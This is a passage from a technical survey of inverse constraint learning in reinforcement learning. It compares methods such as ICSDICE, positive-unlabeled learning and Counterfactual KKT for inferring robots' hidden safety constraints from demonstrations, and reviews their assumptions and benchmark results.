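Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, also dropped the assumption that the reward is known (premise 3). They assume that several experts have different preferences but obey the same constraint. Their learner alternates between grouping the demonstrations, estimating each group's preferences, and adding constraints that make all the demonstrations more probable. On a 6 × 6 grid, it received ten paths from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, without labels showing which expert produced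 each path. It correctly marked the water as forbidden to both, but it also marked several harmless squares that neither expert had visited.

### Guaranteeing the behavior instead of the map

In their 2023 paper on constraints shared by several tasks, Kim and colleagues required less of both the demonstrator and the result. The demonstrator has to be safe but need not be optimal. Their method is the game described earlier between a policy player and a constraint player, with the high-reward policy serving as the cheaper alternative.

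They proved that with enough rounds, one of the learned constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and, on average, violates the true constraint at most slightly more than the expert does. The learned constraint may still be wrong. For example, it could forbid a dry corner of the room if the best route for this task doesn't go there.

Kim and colleagues think recovering the true constraint is the wrong goal for realistic problems. Their condition for recovering it exactly requires as many different optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which would be 200 on a 5 × 5 grid with eight moves per square. They instead assume that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and prove that a learner that has seen enough of them will do well on average on new tasks from the same distribution.

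The main test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with invisible walls. A learner that saw demonstrations of one of the ten tasks inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. A learner that saw demonstrations of all ten approximately recovered the maze.

They also compared their method with their own version of Chou and colleagues' method. On a task with a limit on the robot's position, that version's estimate of the limit was off by 0.311, while their game recovered the limit almost exactly. But because the trajectories had more than 1,000 steps, they had replaced hit-and-run sampling with reinforcement learning. They had also replaced the integer program with a regression. The result therefore shows how a relaxed version performs on long tasks, but doesn't test the labels or the solver that give the original method its guarantees.

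### Higher-reward behavior in recorded data

The methods above need a model or simulator of the robot to find better-scoring behavior. Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) removed this requirement in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*. Their method, ICSDICE, works from a fixed set of recordings that includes the expert's trips and other, less careful ones.

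ICSDICE compares whole patterns of behavior instead of single trajectories. Each policy has a distribution over state-action pairs that describes how often it takes each action in each state. The distribution is *superior* if the policy earns more reward on average than the expert. Liu and colleagues explain that every superior distribution must include at least one pair that violates the constraint, because otherwise a safe policy would outperform an optimal expert. The learner estimates these distributions from the recordings and assigns a penalty to at least one pair in each, choosing among pairs the expert never used.

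This label can be even less specific than one for a single trajectory. Suppose the owner's route is 10 meters long, and another driver takes an 8-meter route across the varnish half the time and an 11-meter dry route the other half. The second driver averages 9.5 meters, so this behavior is superior and must include a violation. But the label covers both routes, so the dry squares on the 11-meter route are also marked as possibly unsafe. Quan and colleagues favor sparse constraints, which helps limit how many of these squares the learner marks as constraints, but sparsity is a prior and can select the wrong ones.

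The inference is as sound as the original proof if a real policy can produce the superior distribution. But an estimate from limited recordings might combine pieces of different trips into behavior that no policy could produce. ICSDICE keeps its estimates close to the recorded data to make this less likely, so it learns little about places the recordings don't cover.

### Better-scoring trajectories as unlabeled data

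*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, by Peng and Billard, treats an alternative even more cautiously. Their learner runs its current policy and collects trajectories with higher reward than the demonstration. They call such a trajectory "potentially unsafe" and leave all its states unlabeled. They label only the demonstrated states, as "safe".

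This is *positive-unlabeled learning*, a standard machine-learning problem in which the learner trains a classifier from labeled examples of one class and an unlabeled mixture of both. A closely related paper, *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), trains a classifier to tell labeled states from unlabeled ones and then moves the classifier's cutoff.

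The cutoff must move because 50 percent can be too high. Suppose a dry square appears 20 times in the demonstrations and 80 times in the alternatives. A classifier would give it a 20 percent chance of being a demonstrated state, and with a 50 percent cutoff would label it unsafe. A wet square never appears in a demonstration and scores near zero, so a cutoff of 10 percent separates the two correctly. But a dry square that no demonstration visits may also score near zero, so the classifier has to generalize from nearby squares to label it correctly.

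This approach tolerates false labels because it doesn't treat any particular trajectory as unsafe. If the owner overlooked a dry gap, the route through it only adds some safe states to the mixture. The learner can also keep trajectories from earlier rounds in the mixture as unlabeled data. However, it loses the useful part of an unsafe label, which is the requirement that at least one state on the trajectory be unsafe. The classifier can label every state on a better-scoring trajectory safe, even when the demonstrator was optimal and at least one of those states must therefore be unsafe.

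### Counterfactual KKT

Counterfactual KKT, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, stays closer to the original argument. It generates alternatives from the demonstrations, as Chou and colleagues did, but relaxes premise 4 by learning the dynamics from the expert's data.

The learner begins by training a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and control. It then generates and tests alternatives, which Zhang and colleagues call counterfactuals:

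1. It takes a stretch of 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. It adds random noise to the expert's controls at each step, 64 times over, and cuts off any value outside the control limits.
3. It uses the learned dynamics to predict where each altered sequence leads. It does the same for the expert's original controls, so that both sides of the comparison come from the same model.
4. It adds up the predicted reward over the 24 steps, plus an estimate of the reward still to come from the final state.
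5. It keeps the alternatives whose total is higher than the expert's. The difference between the totals is the alternative's *advantage*.

The estimate in step 4 corrects for stretches that score well but leave the robot badly placed. Suppose the owner's 24 steps earn −6 and the rest of the trip earns −4. An alternative earns −5 over its 24 steps but ends in a place from which the best safe finish earns −7. Its total of −12 is worse than the owner's −10, so it is not evidence of a violation. If the best safe finish earned −4 instead, the total would be −9, which is better than any safe trip can earn, so at least one of its 24 steps must have violated the constraint.

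The lemma proved earlier, that a positive advantage implies a violation, requires a globally optimal expert, exact dynamics, and the true value of the best safe continuation. The implementation has to estimate the dynamics and the value. The value network learns from the rewards that the expert went on to collect, so its training data has no examples of states without a safe continuation.

The assumption about the expert is also stronger than in the rest of the method, which needs only local optimality. An expert who goes around the wrong side of an obstacle can be locally optimal, and a positive advantage might then come from a safe alternative. The short stretches should make this less common, because 24 steps from a demonstrated state rarely lead all the way around a large obstacle.

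The alternatives can be large changes, however. In the robot tests, the noise had a standard deviation of 2, while every control had to lie between −1 and 1. At least 62 percent of the altered control values therefore end up at one of the limits, whatever control the expert chose. The dynamics network may then have to predict movements quite unlike those it learned from. Zhang and colleagues list this reliance on the model away from the demonstrations as a limitation.

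### Why the training goes beyond the lemma

The learner represents the constraint as a network that gives each state a number, with positive numbers meaning unsafe. The lemma justifies requiring at least one positive number on each alternative the learner keeps, but the training rule is stricter and penalizes the network unless the *average* over all 24 states exceeds a margin. The margin was 1 in the robot tests and 2 in the mazes.

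Suppose only one of the 24 states is unsafe and the network correctly gives the other 23 a value of −0.5. For the average to reach 1, the unsafe state would need a value of 35.5. The network can also satisfy the rule by classifying the safe states as unsafe. The penalty pushes on all 24 values equally, so it doesn't favor the correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues chose the average because it gives the network a smoother training signal than a rule based on the highest value, and because they found that most states on their alternatives were unsafe. They checked whether the states were unsafe on five simulated robots, using the true constraints, which the learner never saw. The last column of the table gives the share of violations in separate recordings of suboptimal behavior.

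| Task | Hidden limit | Kept alternatives with a violation | States on them that violate | States in suboptimal recordings that violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | forward speed | 100% | 85% | 23% |
| BlockedAnt | speed of four joints | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| BlockedHopper | angle of the foot | 92% | 75% | 55% |
| HalfCheetah | position | 95% | 87% | 49% |
| Walker | forward speed | 100% | 97% | 74% |

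The first column of percentages tests the lemma's conclusion. On BlockedHopper, 8 percent of the alternatives that the learner treated as unsafe contained no violation, so the approximations produce some false labels. The next column tests the averaging, and it shows that a quarter of the states that training pushed toward "unsafe" were safe.

These figures are encouraging, but the tasks are favorable. Ant and Walker reward forward speed and also limit it, so almost any improvement breaks the limit. On Walker, even the suboptimal recordings violate the constraint 74 percent of the time, so a rate of 97 percent is only weak evidence for the reward comparison. A better test would compare the alternatives the learner kept with the ones it rejected.

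The averaging would fail by itself. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network only on the alternatives, it classified every state in the suboptimal recordings as unsafe on all five tasks. This is the trivial solution again, since no training example was safe.

The other half of the method supplies the safe examples. It penalizes the network for classifying demonstrated states as unsafe, and it applies a simplified form of the KKT conditions to each demonstrated step. These conditions favor a constraint that explains why the expert didn't make a small improvement at that point. Zhang and colleagues also tried the full conditions, which link each step to the next, but training became numerically unstable. The constraints learned from the simplified conditions alone were too permissive on four of the five tasks. With both halves, the share of states that the network classified as safe was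 off by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 53 for the alternatives alone and 23 for the KKT conditions alone.

### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in four flat mazes, where a robot that controls its acceleration had to avoid a hidden region. They measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions, where 1 is a perfect match. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE, an imitation method that they adapted to produce a map. They also gave ICSDICE and SMODICE recordings that could contain violations. Counterfactual KKT had the highest overlap in every maze, ranging from 0.590 for an obstacle attached to a wall to 0.815 for a disk.

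The comparison counted each method's highest-scoring 15 percent of positions as unsafe. This is fair to methods with different scales, but it doesn't test where each method would have drawn the boundary. The experts were not designed to be globally optimal. A program found short paths on a grid and a controller followed them, which need not give the highest reward. The good overlap therefore suggests that the method can work even when the lemma's assumption doesn't fully hold.

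When a planner used the learned maps, the robot spent 4 to 9 percent of its time in the unsafe region with Counterfactual KKT and 14 to 21 percent with ICSDICE. ICSDICE had higher returns (total rewards) in all four mazes. In the first maze, it averaged −45.8 and a planner that had the true map averaged −58.2, so the higher return was again a sign that the robot was driving through the unsafe region.

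On the five robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues counted the steps that violated a constraint in runs of up to 1,000 steps. They repeated the training ten times and averaged the counts.

| Task | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| BlockedAnt | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| BlockedHopper | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walker | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

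The robots got higher returns than with ICSDICE on BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper and lower returns on the other three tasks. On Ant, the return fell by about 10 percent, from 1,257 to 1,130. SMODICE had even fewer violations on Walker, 37.6, but a much lower return. The HalfCheetah result is the least certain, because violations varied more between repetitions than between the two methods.

These counts measure the robot's final behavior, so they are only indirect evidence about the constraint. On BlockedAnt, the learned constraint scores a random unsafe state above a random safe one only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, yet the robot broke the limit on fewer than 2 percent of its steps. The final policy also learned from the suboptimal recordings, after the learned constraint had filtered out the steps it classified as unsafe. The claim that the method needs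 no unsafe data therefore applies to learning the constraint, not to the whole test.

One comparison supports the reward test itself. When the learner kept the top quarter of alternatives instead of those that beat the expert's controls, average violations rose on all five tasks, for example from 17.6 to 27.3 on BlockedHopper.

Besides the quality of the learned model, Zhang and colleagues list as limitations the simplified KKT conditions, the need to adjust weights for each environment, and the reliance on a known reward with a known gradient. They also tested a learned approximation of the reward. On HalfCheetah, this led to 133.5 violations when the network matched only the reward's values, and 51.1 when it also matched the true gradient. A learner that didn't know the reward would not have that gradient to match.

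### When failure is no longer avoidable

So far, "unsafe" has described states that break the constraint. But a robot that can't stop at once can be in danger before it breaks the constraint. Suppose the delivery robot is on dry floor 1 meter from the varnish and moving straight toward it, but needs 2 meters to stop and can't turn in time. It hasn't violated the constraint yet, but no choice of controls can prevent a violation. In control engineering, a failure region's *backward reachable tube* is the set of all states from which the system can't avoid that region.

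Safe demonstrations never contain a dry state from which the robot must slide onto the varnish, unless the trip ends before it does. An optimal owner would drive the same routes if these dry states were also forbidden, because every complete trip through one of them was already unsafe. A learner therefore can't determine from the routes whether the constraint covers only the varnish or these dry states too.

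The original grid method leaves this question open. If its premises hold and the grid is accurate, the true unsafe set stays in the version space, so the method never labels a dry state as guaranteed unsafe. The statistical methods lack this guarantee and tend to mark as unsafe any states that better-scoring behavior visits and the expert doesn't, such as those in the last dry meter before the varnish.

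Counterfactual KKT can also mark such states for two other reasons. First, the averaging raises the values of all the states on the way to a violation. On HalfCheetah, none of the kept alternatives violated the constraint at the first step, but 83 percent did at the last. Some of those early states may not be dangerous, since the robot could still have turned back. Second, the learned value can be too optimistic about a final state in which the robot is heading for the varnish. The learner may then keep an alternative that hasn't violated anything within its 24 steps and train the network to label it unsafe.

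A map that includes these states can be useful for the robot that supplied the data, because a controller that plans only one step ahead needs the map to mark where it's too late to brake. But the extra region depends on the robot as well as the varnish. At 2 meters per second, a robot that can slow down by 1 meter per second every second needs 2 meters to stop, while one with brakes four times as strong needs half a meter. At that speed, a map learned from the first robot would keep the second off 1.5 meters of floor it could safely use. A map learned from the second robot would be dangerous for the first, because it would let the first get too close to the varnish to stop in time.

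Scobee and Sastry first choose a constraint, then separately use the known dynamics to work out its consequences. If the constraint leaves a state with no permitted action, they also forbid every action that is certain to lead to that state, and repeat this until there are no more actions to forbid. The learned constraint can then be reused on a new robot, with only its consequences recalculated.

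Random outcomes complicate this because people usually submit only their successful trips. If a turn makes the robot skid onto the varnish one time in ten and the owner discards those recordings, the turn will look perfectly safe in the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry suggest adjusting the predicted outcomes to match what an observer of the selected trips would see, and note that the adjusted predictions don't describe how the system really moves.

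The maze comparison can't show which kind of region Counterfactual KKT learned, because Zhang and colleagues evaluated every position with the robot at rest, and a robot at rest outside the forbidden region can always stay where it is. To find out, they would have to query the learned constraint at the same positions with the robot moving toward the obstacle.
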